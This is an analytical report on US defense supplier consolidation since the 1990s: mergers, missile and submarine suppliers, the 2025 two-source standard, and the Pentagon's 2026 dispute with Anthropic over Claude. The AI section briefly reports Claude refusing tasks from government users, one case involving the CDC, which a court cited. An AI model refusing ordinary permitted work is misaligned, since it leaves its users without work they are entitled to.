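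The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 12 points, rather than the estimated 6.8, and the simple correlation between concentration and competition implies an effect of less than 1 point. The mergers made competition rarer than it would otherwise have been, but the share of contracts awarded competitively across all contractors still rose from 70.5 percent in 1990 to 77.4 percent in 2000.

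### The evidence on prices

Carril and Duggan found no evidence that the government's costs rose, even though less competition ought to mean higher prices. The contract records do not show how many units the Pentagon bought, so lower spending in a market could mean lower prices or smaller orders. Carril and Duggan therefore also compared 194 major weapons programs, 118 of which belonged to companies that took part in the mergers. After a merger, a program's total cost was 1 to 2 percent higher than expected from the other programs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

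That range is wide enough to include a true increase of a little over 10 percent, which is about what some studies say competition saves on a major weapon. The comparison would also miss any price increase that spread to companies that had not merged. Losing a competitor matters most when the government chooses a company for a new weapon, but the study could observe few such choices because most of the programs began before the mergers and the data end in 2001. The study does not measure quality, so a company that kept its price steady but did less testing would appear to have done no harm.

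Carril and Duggan think the government's power as a buyer probably held prices down. About 70 percent of Lockheed Martin's revenue comes from the US government, so overcharging on one program could lose the company the next one. The savings from closing factories may also have offset higher profit margins, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. The difference matters for other markets, because buying power protects a government only where it is a large customer, while savings on fixed costs require half-empty factories.

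In an earlier study, the economist Nayantara Hensel found that costs changed after consolidation for only 50 to 65 percent of the weapon systems she examined. Carril and Duggan improved on her method by comparing these programs with others whose contractors had not merged.

The Department of Defense wrote in 2022 that studies had not found a strong correlation between consolidation and higher program prices. This is weaker than saying that prices did not rise. It is probably not independent of Carril and Duggan's finding, since the same report cites them on another point. GAO's *Defense Industry* (1998) had found little sign of harm to weapons programs but noted that many of the mergers were recent. The evidence makes a large general price increase before 2001 unlikely, but it is of little use for judging the years since.

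Perry has cited the F-35's rising cost as an example of the effects of reduced competition, but the example is doubtful because Boeing and Lockheed Martin both built prototypes and competed for the program until October 2001. The Pentagon then chose one company to make the aircraft, as it usually had before the mergers.

### Surge capacity, innovation and influence

According to the 2022 report, consolidation can make supplies less secure and weaken the incentive to innovate, even if prices do not rise. The war in Ukraine made the concern about supplies urgent. In January 2023 Halimah Najieb-Locke, the Pentagon official responsible for the industrial base, said that relying on fewer contractors "impacts everybody's ability to ramp production" (Thropp 2023).

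Mullins argues that the mergers are not to blame for the lack of spare capacity. By 1965 the Army had kept only 26 of its 40 ammunition plants, with eight of them operating, and it was short of ammunition when it went to war in Vietnam. Between 1990 and 2001 the number of government facilities in the ammunition industry fell from 28 to 13, and the number of contractor facilities from 163 to 69. Companies in every industry were also adopting just-in-time manufacturing, in which parts arrive only when a factory needs them. Pentagon contracts did not require spare capacity, so companies had no reason to pay for it.

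This is convincing as an account of why shortages keep recurring, but it understates the 1993 policy's responsibility for them. The factory space that companies closed to save money could have been used to increase production in a war. If the Pentagon counts the closures as savings, it must also accept responsibility for the lost capacity. Gansler openly acknowledged the choice in 1998. He thought it unlikely that the country would need to increase production of aircraft, ships or tanks during a war, because building them would take longer than the fighting. But he said that munitions and spare parts would still need some standby capacity, and munitions were in short supply when Ukraine needed them in 2022.

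Evidence on innovation is scarcer. Carril and Duggan did not study it, and the government's case against Lockheed Martin never reached a judgment. Carril and Duggan's lists of the largest contractors do show a change in the kind of company that supplied the Pentagon. IBM, Westinghouse, Unisys and the telephone company GTE were all in the top 20 in 1990, and none was in 2000. These companies sold mainly to commercial customers, and their departure left the Pentagon more reliant on defense specialists. That may have cut it off from some commercial technology, but most of these companies chose to sell their defense businesses, and a ban on mergers would not have made them want to stay.

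Fewer, larger contractors may also have more political influence. Carril and Duggan raise the possibility that officials became more inclined to favor these companies, but say they lack the data to test it. Mullins notes that President Eisenhower warned about the industry's power in 1961, when there were many more companies. Adding a second supplier does not necessarily reduce lobbying. Supporters in Congress kept General Electric's alternative engine for the F-35 funded for years after the Pentagon had tried to cancel it.

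### Would the suppliers have left anyway?

Defenders of the Pentagon's policy say that falling demand would have removed many of these companies even without the dinner. The number of companies supplying key defense sectors fell from 118,489 to 38,007 between 1982 and 1987, according to a 1989 study by a Washington research center that Mullins cites. The drop is so large that some of it may come from how the study counted suppliers. The budget was rising for most of those years, so neither the end of the Cold War nor the Last Supper can explain the drop. Mullins also cites research by Ryan Brady and Victoria Greenfield, who concluded that the industry would have consolidated without the Pentagon's explicit approval.

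Hensel found that defense mergers followed the number of mergers in the whole economy more closely than they followed Pentagon spending. A 2018 study that the Pentagon cites seems to conflict with this finding. According to the study, defense mergers and acquisitions were worth $10 billion to $11 billion a year when defense spending was falling, and $4.5 billion a year when it grew after September 2001. In the 1990s American companies of all kinds were merging while the defense budget fell, so it is hard to say how much each trend contributed to defense mergers.

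Judging by the timing, the Pentagon's policy played a larger role in the mergers than its defenders allow. Defense budgets had been falling since the mid-1980s, but the five largest companies' share of contract spending stayed roughly constant for nine years. It began to rise quickly in 1994, the year after Perry's dinner and the change in the rules on restructuring costs. A merger boom was also beginning in the rest of the economy, so the policy was not necessarily the cause. But lower budgets alone do not explain why the largest companies waited until then to merge.

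Some suppliers would certainly have disappeared, because the military bought too little in the 1990s to sustain 13 missile makers without paying most of them to stand idle. The government had more control over how many remained, since it could have opposed the merger of Boeing and McDonnell Douglas as it later opposed that of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. A larger budget did not bring the lost companies back. In 2020 the Pentagon spent roughly twice as much on contracts as it had in 2000, after inflation, and still counted three makers of tactical missiles.

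## Merger control and the rebuilding of suppliers since 1998

Most of the large defense mergers had gone through by the time the government stopped Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman in 1998. Since then, the government has opposed or restricted some mergers among the remaining companies. It has also divided submarine orders between two shipyards to keep both open, and recently it has paid for new suppliers of missiles and rocket motors. The war with Iran, which began in early 2026, has made the need for those suppliers urgent.

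### Who decides on a merger

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce the antitrust laws, decide whether to challenge a merger between two Pentagon suppliers, and they may have to convince a court to stop it. The Pentagon advises them but cannot block a merger itself, as GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2023) explains. In 2023 companies generally had to report a deal worth more than $111.4 million and wait 30 days before completing it. During that time the antitrust agency asks affected customers, including the Pentagon, whether the deal would reduce competition. In fiscal year 2021 about 98 percent of mergers across all industries went ahead after this first review. For the rest, the agency demands more documents and then clears the deal, negotiates conditions or sues.

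Antitrust officials told GAO that they consider risks to national security or innovation only if they can link those risks to a loss of competition. If two companies that do not compete with each other merged and closed a spare factory, the military would lose wartime capacity, but the agencies would have no reason to object.

An agency that objects to a merger can try to block it, require the companies to sell part of their business (a divestiture), or impose conduct rules on the merged company.

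| Merger | Year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| General Dynamics and Newport News | 2001 | The Justice Department sued, and Northrop Grumman bought Newport News instead |
| Northrop Grumman and Orbital ATK | 2018 | The FTC imposed conduct rules |
| Harris and L3 | 2019 | Harris had to sell its night-vision business |
| United Technologies and Raytheon | 2020 | The companies had to sell businesses in military radios, GPS receivers and space optics |
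| Lockheed Martin and Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2022 | The FTC sued, and Lockheed Martin gave up |
| L3Harris and Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2023 | The FTC let the purchase proceed |

Divestiture works best when both companies make the same product and one of the businesses can survive under a new owner. For example, United Technologies and Raytheon both made military airborne radios, so Raytheon sold its radio business. When a company buys its own supplier, there may be no duplicate business to sell. In those cases, agencies have often relied on rules on the merged company's conduct, and the 2018 purchase of a rocket motor maker was a hard test of those rules.

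### From six motor makers to two

Most American missiles use a solid rocket motor, which is a casing filled with a rubbery mixture of fuel and oxidizer. The United States had six makers of these motors in 1995 and two about ten years later. Alliant Techsystems (ATK) bought Hercules's rocket business in 1995 and Thiokol in 2001, and Aerojet bought Atlantic Research's motor business in 2003. Pratt & Whitney closed its motor plant in California after explosions there in 2003.

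With so few motor makers left, a production problem at one could hold up a whole missile program. Around 2010, ATK began having trouble making AMRAAM air-to-air missile motors that worked reliably in extreme cold, and missile deliveries fell far behind. Raytheon, the missile's only maker since the mergers of the 1990s, had to go abroad for a second source of motors, the Norwegian company Nammo.

In 2018 Northrop Grumman bought Orbital ATK, the company formed when ATK's rocket business merged with Orbital Sciences. Northrop also competed for missile contracts, so the purchase gave it a supplier of rocket motors that its rivals needed. Northrop could charge them more, deliver late or pass their designs to its own missile engineers. The FTC allowed the purchase on condition that Northrop sell motors to competitors on non-discriminatory terms and keep their confidential information away from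 its missile business. The Pentagon would appoint a compliance officer to monitor this.

Rules of this kind cannot make the bidders equal. Suppose the motors for one large missile cost Northrop $20 million to build and it charges every missile maker $23 million. A rival has to recover that $23 million in its bid. Northrop's own missile business pays the same price, but the company keeps the $3 million margin, so it can afford to bid $3 million less for the missile.

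Boeing withdrew from the contest for the Sentinel intercontinental missile in July 2019, saying that Northrop's control of the motors gave Northrop an unfair advantage. The FTC later began to investigate whether Northrop had complied with the order. Boeing may also have left because it expected to lose, so its withdrawal does not prove that Northrop violated the order. But the order was supposed to protect competition for missiles, and the first big contest after the merger ended with one bidder.

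Lockheed Martin agreed in December 2020 to buy Aerojet Rocketdyne, the other large motor maker, for $4.4 billion. It promised to keep supplying its rivals. This time the FTC would not accept conduct rules, and it sued in January 2022. Lockheed abandoned the purchase the next month. The FTC's new leaders were more skeptical of such rules, but the case was also different because Aerojet was the last large American motor maker not owned by a missile company, and Lockheed was a much bigger missile maker than Northrop.

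L3Harris, an electronics company, bought Aerojet for $4.7 billion in July 2023. It did not compete with Aerojet's main customers to build complete missiles, so it had much less reason to favor one of them.

Blocking Lockheed's purchase kept Aerojet independent of the missile makers but did not increase its output. Orders rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Aerojet's customers complained that its motors arrived late. A government that wants more production has to pay for it separately.

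### Public money for motor plants

Much of that money came through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government invest in factories it needs for defense.

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne, 2023 | Expanding and modernizing its existing plants | $215.6 million |
| Anduril, 2025 | A new motor plant in Mississippi | $14.3 million |
| Pacific Scientific Energetic Materials | A device that prevents a motor from igniting by accident | $27.3 million |
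| L3Harris's missile business, announced 2026 | An investment in the business that includes Aerojet's motor plants | $1 billion |

A motor plant can't deliver without its own suppliers. Defense Daily's *DoD Awards DPA Funds To Solid Rocket Motor Component Supplier PacSci* reports an award to one such supplier for the safety device.

Aerojet, the established company, received about 15 times as much from the first award as Anduril did from the second. This is reasonable if the aim is to produce more missiles soon, because Aerojet's motors had already passed their tests, but it does less to create a competitor. Anduril, which began as a maker of surveillance systems and drones, entered the rocket motor business by buying a small company in 2023, and it put more of its own money than the government's into the Mississippi plant. X-Bow and Ursa Major, two younger rocket companies, have also received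 military contracts to develop motors.

The $1 billion investment also gives the Pentagon a financial interest in one motor maker while it buys from that company's competitors. If one of those competitors proposes a merger, the Pentagon would advise the antitrust agencies on a deal that could affect the value of its own stake.

### After a merger is complete

The Pentagon's 2022 report on competition proposed watching mergers more closely, as Lopez wrote in *DOD Report*, an article by the department's news service. In its 2023 review, GAO found that the Pentagon assessed an average of 40 mergers a year between fiscal years 2018 and 2022. The most recent annual total the Pentagon had published was about 400 mergers, for fiscal year 2017. The years differ, but the Pentagon was probably examining about one merger in ten.

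The Pentagon office that assessed mergers had only two or three people. Most of its assessments began when an antitrust agency was reviewing a large deal, so they concentrated on competition. Pentagon policy also called for assessing risks to national security and innovation, but officials did not routinely do this. The policy also did not make clear which smaller mergers deserved attention. A company that makes the only suitable valve for a missile might be worth far less than $111.4 million, in which case its buyer would not have to notify the antitrust agencies.

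GAO also found that the Pentagon generally did not check whether the risks it had identified came true, and that Pentagon policy did not require such checks. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers urge DOD to play larger role in scrutinizing mergers* (2024), the Pentagon became involved after a merger only when the antitrust agencies asked, which had happened twice in a decade. Northrop's purchase of Orbital ATK was presumably one of the two cases.

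The Pentagon accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, including one that it monitor the risks it identifies in mergers. Without monitoring, officials cannot learn from past cases whether a divestiture works better than conduct rules, or whether a merger that worried them did any harm.

### Sharing work between two submarine yards

Blocking a merger does not help if there is too little work for two companies. The Navy had this problem in the 1990s with nuclear submarines, which only Electric Boat in Connecticut and Newport News in Virginia could build. It had planned 29 Seawolf-class submarines but bought three. Between fiscal years 1992 and 1997 it ordered one submarine, the third Seawolf. The Pentagon justified that purchase largely as a way to keep Electric Boat working until the next class was ready.

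The Pentagon wanted Electric Boat to build all of the next submarine class, the Virginia, while Newport News relied on aircraft carrier work. Congress insisted on keeping both yards in the submarine business. In 1997 the yards proposed to build each submarine together, and Congress agreed. Each yard builds its own fixed set of sections for every submarine, and the two take turns on the reactor compartment and final assembly.

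This arrangement avoids part of the usual cost of splitting an order. Because each yard repeats its own sections on every submarine, it loses experience only on the work that alternates. Suppose the alternating work is a third of the total cost and follows an 85 percent learning curve. Dividing it evenly would add about 6 percent to the program's cost, compared with 17.6 percent if each yard built half the submarines by itself. The Navy also pays for two sets of overhead and for barges to carry sections between the yards.

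The arrangement saves money but makes supply easier to interrupt. Electric Boat and Newport News each need sections from the other to finish a submarine, so a long stoppage at either yard would eventually stop both. The arrangement does preserve a second group of workers and managers who know how to build nuclear submarines. Either yard could learn to make the other's sections, but this would probably take years.

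Electric Boat and Newport News do not compete on price for the Virginia class. So when General Dynamics, which owned Electric Boat, tried to buy Newport News in 2001, it could argue that little competition was left to lose. The Justice Department still sued, with the Pentagon's support. A single owner would have faced no rival for any future submarine design, and the government could not easily have undone the merger.

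Submarines still arrive late even though the Navy has kept two yards. The Navy has ordered about two Virginias a year since fiscal year 2011, but from 2022 the yards were building only about 1.2 a year. In a 2024 review, the Navy found that Virginias under construction were running two to three years late. It expected the first submarine of the larger Columbia class, which will carry nuclear missiles, to be 12 to 16 months late. Two of the causes of that delay were a late bow section from Newport News and late turbine generators from Northrop Grumman.

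Both yards are short of experienced workers, and they buy from many of the same suppliers. The Navy says the number of companies supplying submarine parts fell from about 17,000 to about 5,000 after the Cold War. The Navy and the Pentagon spent more than $5.8 billion to strengthen shipyards and their suppliers between fiscal years 2014 and 2023, and planned to spend another $12.6 billion by 2028. Much of this money was for submarines.

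The second yard was probably still worth keeping, because without Newport News, Electric Boat would now have to build two classes of submarine alone. But while Congress kept the two companies at the top of the supply chain in business for twenty years, most of the companies below them disappeared, and the Navy is now paying to replace the lost capacity.

### The two-source standard of November 2025

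The Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, announced its two-source standard together with the Acquisition Transformation Strategy. The standard is in a memorandum by the secretary, Pete Hegseth, which the department's *Secretary of War Announces Acquisition Reform* lists as a separate document. The strategy does not include the standard and refers more broadly to using "the competitive forces of multiple sources of development, production, and sustainment".

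The memorandum calls for a "two-to-production" standard. *From DAS to WAS* (2025), by the law firm Covington, defines this as "at least two qualified sources for critical program content", unless an official waives the requirement. *Secretary Hegseth Issues Directives to Transform Acquisition Process and Defense Industrial Base*, by the law firm Wiley, adds that the standard applies where appropriate.

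*Discussion on Hegseth memo*, a briefing by Hastings (2026) for the Aerospace Corporation, a research center that works for the government, gives a fuller wording. In that version, programs keep two sources "at the appropriate system decomposition level through initial production", and each service's head of acquisition may grant waivers. The briefing may follow an earlier text, since its title for the memorandum differs from the published one. Defense-Aerospace's *Defense Department Draft Memo Reveals Major Restructuring of Military Weapons Procurement* describes the same time limit in a leaked draft.

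A program could meet the standard by having two makers of a motor while one company builds the missile, because "system decomposition level" means the level at which engineers divide a weapon into parts. The time limit may matter even more, because a program that drops its second source after initial production could pay to set it up and then lose it before getting any savings. Serious price competition for the Tomahawk cruise missile began only with the third yearly order.

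Managers will also have reason to ask for waivers. Hastings reports that the Pentagon will grade its groups of programs on scorecards. The primary measures are how long it takes to get from an approved need to a weapon's first use and to its full use. The number of dual-sourced components and production lines is a secondary measure. Adding another supplier often takes time at the start, so a manager who wants a good primary score may prefer not to add one.

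Hegseth emphasized speed over savings. In the speech announcing the reforms, he promised to "pursue multi-source procurements at every opportunity", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth*. The magazine reported that skeptics worried the Pentagon would fund several programs and spend more than necessary. Jerry McGinn, an industrial policy specialist who supported the reforms, warned that earlier reforms had failed for lack of follow-through and that the Pentagon had just cut its acquisition workforce.

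Detailed guidance on the standard was due within 180 days, or by early May 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published how many programs meet the standard or how many waivers it has granted.

The reforms also favor "other transactions", flexible agreements that the Pentagon has used for missiles and for its early contracts with AI developers. These agreements are exempt from the 1984 competition law (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A program that uses one does not need that law's authority to exclude the existing supplier, so it can bring in a second company with less paperwork.

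### Missiles for the Iran war

The war with Iran used up interceptors much faster than factories could replace them. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon pushes defense companies to boost weapons production* (2026) cites estimates from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organization.

| Interceptor | Before the war | At the April ceasefire | August 2026 |
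|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | 2,330 | 1,030 | 759–827 |
| THAAD | 452 | 232–262 | 234–278 |

On August 5, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg gave companies at most 21 days to submit plans for faster deliveries or higher output. President Trump denied that there was a shortage and said the country had "massive amounts" of munitions.

The largest new agreements went to companies that were already the only makers of their missiles. In August, Al-Monitor's *Pentagon inks 7-year missile-production deal amid Iran war shortage* (2026) reported one of these agreements, probably the Patriot agreement with Lockheed Martin that VTC News' Vietnamese report *Mỹ đạt thỏa thuận mua hệ thống tên lửa Patriot* values at more than $58 billion. The Pentagon brought in additional companies mainly for one component and for cheaper, newly designed missiles.

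| Item | Company | Plan | Effect on the number of suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 interceptor | Lockheed Martin | Purchases from fiscal year 2026 to 2032; capacity to triple to 2,000 a year by the end of 2030 | Still one |
| Tomahawk cruise missile | RTX, Raytheon's parent | Production for the US to rise from about 60 to 1,000 a year | Still one |
| Rocket motor for the PAC-3 | Northrop Grumman | A $2 billion, seven-year framework agreement | Rises from one to two |
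| Low-cost missiles launched from containers | Anduril, CoAspire, Leidos and Zone 5 | 10,000 missiles | Four companies with separate designs |
| Blackbeard hypersonic missile | Castelion | At least 500 a year | One new company |

Expanding an existing line is the quickest way to get more of a missile that already works, but it makes a second producer harder to justify later. Lockheed plans to spend $8 billion to $9 billion on its factories by 2030, and a government that has agreed to keep those factories busy until 2032 will not want to give much of the work to a newcomer. The Tomahawk, which had two producers in the 1980s, is now returning to high production with one.

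The clearest example of a new second source is Northrop Grumman, for the Patriot motor. Defense Daily's *Northrop Grumman To Produce SRMs For PAC-3 Missiles As Second Source* reports that Northrop's version passed qualification in June 2026 and that the company expected a production order later in the year. This should help with capacity and continuity of supply. But Northrop's motor business is the former ATK, and L3Harris's Aerojet plants already made the motor, so both suppliers come from the pair of companies that has dominated the industry for twenty years.

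The low-cost missiles do bring in more companies. Hernandez (2026), in *Pentagon strikes deal for 10,000 containerized missiles*, reports that the four companies were to supply test missiles from June. All four could fail, or one could do so well that the Pentagon drops the others. Castelion's agreement covers two years and can run for up to five. The Pentagon was still seeking the authority and money to buy thousands more missiles. These are strike weapons, so they cannot replace the interceptors that the war used up.

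In August, experts quoted by Novelly and Williams (2026), *There's no shortcut to replenish US munitions stockpiles*, thought the new agreements would not quickly refill the stockpiles. Tripling Patriot capacity to 2,000 interceptors a year implies a present capacity of about 670. The United States has used roughly 1,500 more interceptors than it has replaced, so at the present rate it would need more than two years to make up the difference, even if it fired none and sold none to allies. In April, before further fighting, CSIS estimated that missile stocks in general could take up to four years to recover.

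### Why a second source takes years

A company with a working rocket motor still has to qualify it for each missile. Small differences in the propellant or the way it cures can change how the motor burns. Engineers X-ray motors for cracks, test-fire motors after heating, chilling and shaking them, and check that motors do not explode in a fire or when dropped. Then they fly the motor in the missile. A failure late in testing can send the company back to the start. Feinberg told companies that "years-long development cycles are not acceptable", but the military could shorten qualification much further only by accepting a higher risk that missiles fail.

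The Pentagon could save some time by testing in parallel or by using the same standards for similar parts. Hastings lists common qualification standards and permanent test facilities among the planned reforms. These reforms would help most with electronics and software. Suitable test sites for motors are limited because a large motor can explode.

Money alone does not guarantee output either. Defense One reported in August 2026 that the Army had given General Dynamics $533 million for an artillery plant in Texas that produced nothing.

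Once a second supplier qualifies, it needs steady orders. If the military buys fewer motors, both plants have to spread their fixed costs over less output, and officials will be tempted to close the second line, as they were after the Cold War.

In its strategy, the Department of War admits that it has often cut munitions purchases to cover shortfalls in other programs. The seven-year agreements are meant to stop this, but Congress controls the money. In August 2026 the defense spending bill was stalled. Lawmakers were angry about the war and were resisting a request to raise Pentagon spending from about $900 billion to $1.5 trillion. VTC News reported that industry executives welcomed the agreements but told the government they needed the money from Congress before they could invest heavily in parts and capacity. The terms and delivery dates of many agreements were still under negotiation.

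Even with steady orders, two suppliers can depend on the same company further down the supply chain. Boeing makes the seeker that guides every current PAC-3 interceptor to its target, so a second motor supplier does not help if seekers run short. The Department of War often does not know where such dependencies are. It wrote in its strategy that the military services "do not have the supply chain sufficiently mapped" to foresee problems, and that the prime contractors do not either.

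Rocket propellant is the best-documented example. About 70 percent of the weight of a typical solid propellant is ammonium perchlorate, which supplies the oxygen. In 1988 the United States had two producers, both in Henderson, Nevada. An explosion destroyed one plant that May, and the other stopped production for a time. American Pacific, which had owned the destroyed plant, built a new one in Utah. In 1998 it bought its competitor's perchlorate business for about $39 million and became the only large American producer.

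Northrop and some of the newer motor companies have been working on their own supplies of perchlorate. Until those are ready, an accident at the plant in Utah could stop production at nearly every motor maker in the country, including the new ones. The price of the sale that created this dependence, even adjusted for inflation, would have fallen below the 2023 threshold for notifying the antitrust agencies.

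## The Pentagon's AI suppliers in 2025 and 2026

Qualifying a new supplier of rocket motors can take years, but in 2026 the Pentagon replaced its main supplier of AI for classified work in a little over seven months. It had not planned the change, which came during a dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over how the military could use them.

### Four contracts, one main model

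In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). The companies were to develop "agentic" uses of AI, in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question. Each contract had a ceiling of $200 million, so the Pentagon could spend much less.

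The Pentagon therefore had four frontier developers under contract, but it depended on one of them, Anthropic, for classified work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security users, in March 2025. Anthropic had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

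Much of this use went through the Maven Smart System, a platform for organizing intelligence run by the software company Palantir. Analysts use Maven to review satellite images and drone footage. Claude and other language models then helped them identify possible targets and write one-page reports, according to BBC reporting relayed by TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, later said it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model", regardless of any dispute. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him asking what would have happened if that model had fallen behind its competitors. TechSpot more cautiously describes Claude as one of the few models available in classified settings. Comparable models were on sale, so Claude was a single source rather than a sole source.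 But another model had to pass the Pentagon's security reviews before it could take over Claude's classified work.

The Pentagon also had only one model, Google's Gemini, on GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work that it opened in December 2025 to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Officials said that Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would soon follow.

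### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic's terms for the military already permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The company agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

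The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and military commanders should decide how to fight, and that a supplier that sets its own limits on use could interfere in an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Having to make that call would be a serious defect in wartime software even if the company always agreed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made a similar argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, about the uncertainty created when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

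Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would protect Americans less than it seems to. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

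The limits were also weaker in practice than one might think from the argument about them. They existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not change a model or shut it down after delivery.

Anthropic's position is easier to defend on weapons than on surveillance. Manufacturers often warn that a product is unfit for a particular use, and Anthropic knew more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails. Its limit on surveillance rested partly on a judgment about what the law ought to forbid, and officials could reasonably say that a supplier should not make that judgment. Either way, the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from someone else, but it went much further.

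### The announcement and the formal designation

On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, because he would be treating Claude as a danger to national security in one case and as essential to it in the other.

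Sources date the designation to February or March because it happened in stages:

- On February 27 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.
- On March 3 Hegseth signed the formal determination. Anthropic received the letter the next day.
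- On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which meant by about September 1.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because Hegseth had used two laws. The dates for the Washington case come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
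|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk the law covers | An adversary sabotages or subverts a national security system | Someone sabotages or otherwise manipulates a product |
| First ruling | March 26: suspended the government's measures | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

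In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. One piece of evidence was an email Michael sent Amodei the day after Hegseth signed the determination, saying "we are very close here" on a contract. That is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. According to Lin's order, the government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

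The appeals court in Washington found no such retaliation and held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the judges also relied on occasions when Claude had refused tasks from government users. One known refusal, in 2025, involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied.

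The appeals court did not require evidence of malice. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. Since the same is true of every AI developer, the ruling seems to let the Pentagon exclude almost any developer it has a reason to distrust. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

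Together the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, while Lin's decision strikes down the wider bans. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On November 18 the government urged the court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

### Eight companies, but fewer models

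The Pentagon looked for replacements while the lawsuits continued. In April its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, confirmed that it was expanding its use of Gemini for classified work. "Overreliance on one vendor is never a good thing," he said, according to Business Today. In May the Pentagon announced agreements to put more companies' AI on its secret and top-secret networks. It said this would avoid "vendor lock", which its two-source standard for weapons is also meant to reduce.

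A Reuters report carried by The Indian Express names seven companies. TechSpot lists eight because it includes Oracle. Several of the companies mainly provide the computers that models run on, so neither figure is a count of the different models the Pentagon can use.

| Company | July 2025 contract | May 2026 agreement | What it mainly supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | GPT models, used in ChatGPT |
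| Google | Yes | Yes | Gemini models, and cloud computing |
| SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI | Yes, as xAI | Yes | Grok models |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Claude models |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Chips, and the open Nemotron models |
| Reflection AI | No | Yes | Open models, but it had released none by May |
| Microsoft | No | Yes | Cloud computing |
| Amazon Web Services | No | Yes | Cloud computing |
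| Oracle | No | Only in TechSpot's list | Cloud computing |

Three of the four model families from July 2025 remain: GPT, Gemini and Grok. Nemotron is a fourth, and Reflection could add a fifth. TechSpot notes that the cloud companies build models too, so the count could be higher. But a cloud company may also be delivering a model that another company on the list developed, which would then be counted twice. The families are independent only in that different companies trained them, and they may still run on the same chips and in the same data centers.

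The Pentagon has more models cleared for classified work than it had in 2025, when it depended mainly on Claude. But it has lost Anthropic, one of the four frontier developers it had under contract. If it had kept Anthropic and cleared the other three, it would have had four developers available for classified work.

ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). All three are authorized for sensitive but unclassified data, so their presence on the portal does not show they are cleared for secret networks.

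### How long the switch took

Newer AI companies told Reuters that the military had cut the time it takes to get onto its secret and top-secret networks from 18 months or more to less than three months. If that is accurate and the change lasts, it may matter more than any single agreement, because a buyer that can clear a new model in three months is much less dependent on its current one. However, the figure comes from companies that benefited from the change, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published which steps it shortened. Access to the unclassified portal, GenAI.mil, was slower, with ChatGPT and Grok arriving almost nine months after officials said they would soon follow Gemini.

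A model also has to pass tests similar to those that qualify a weapon. For each new version of Claude, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies checked its security, gave it prompts resembling real tasks, and compared its answers with those of earlier models and people. A new version replaces the old one completely, so even a buyer that stays with one developer has to repeat these tests.

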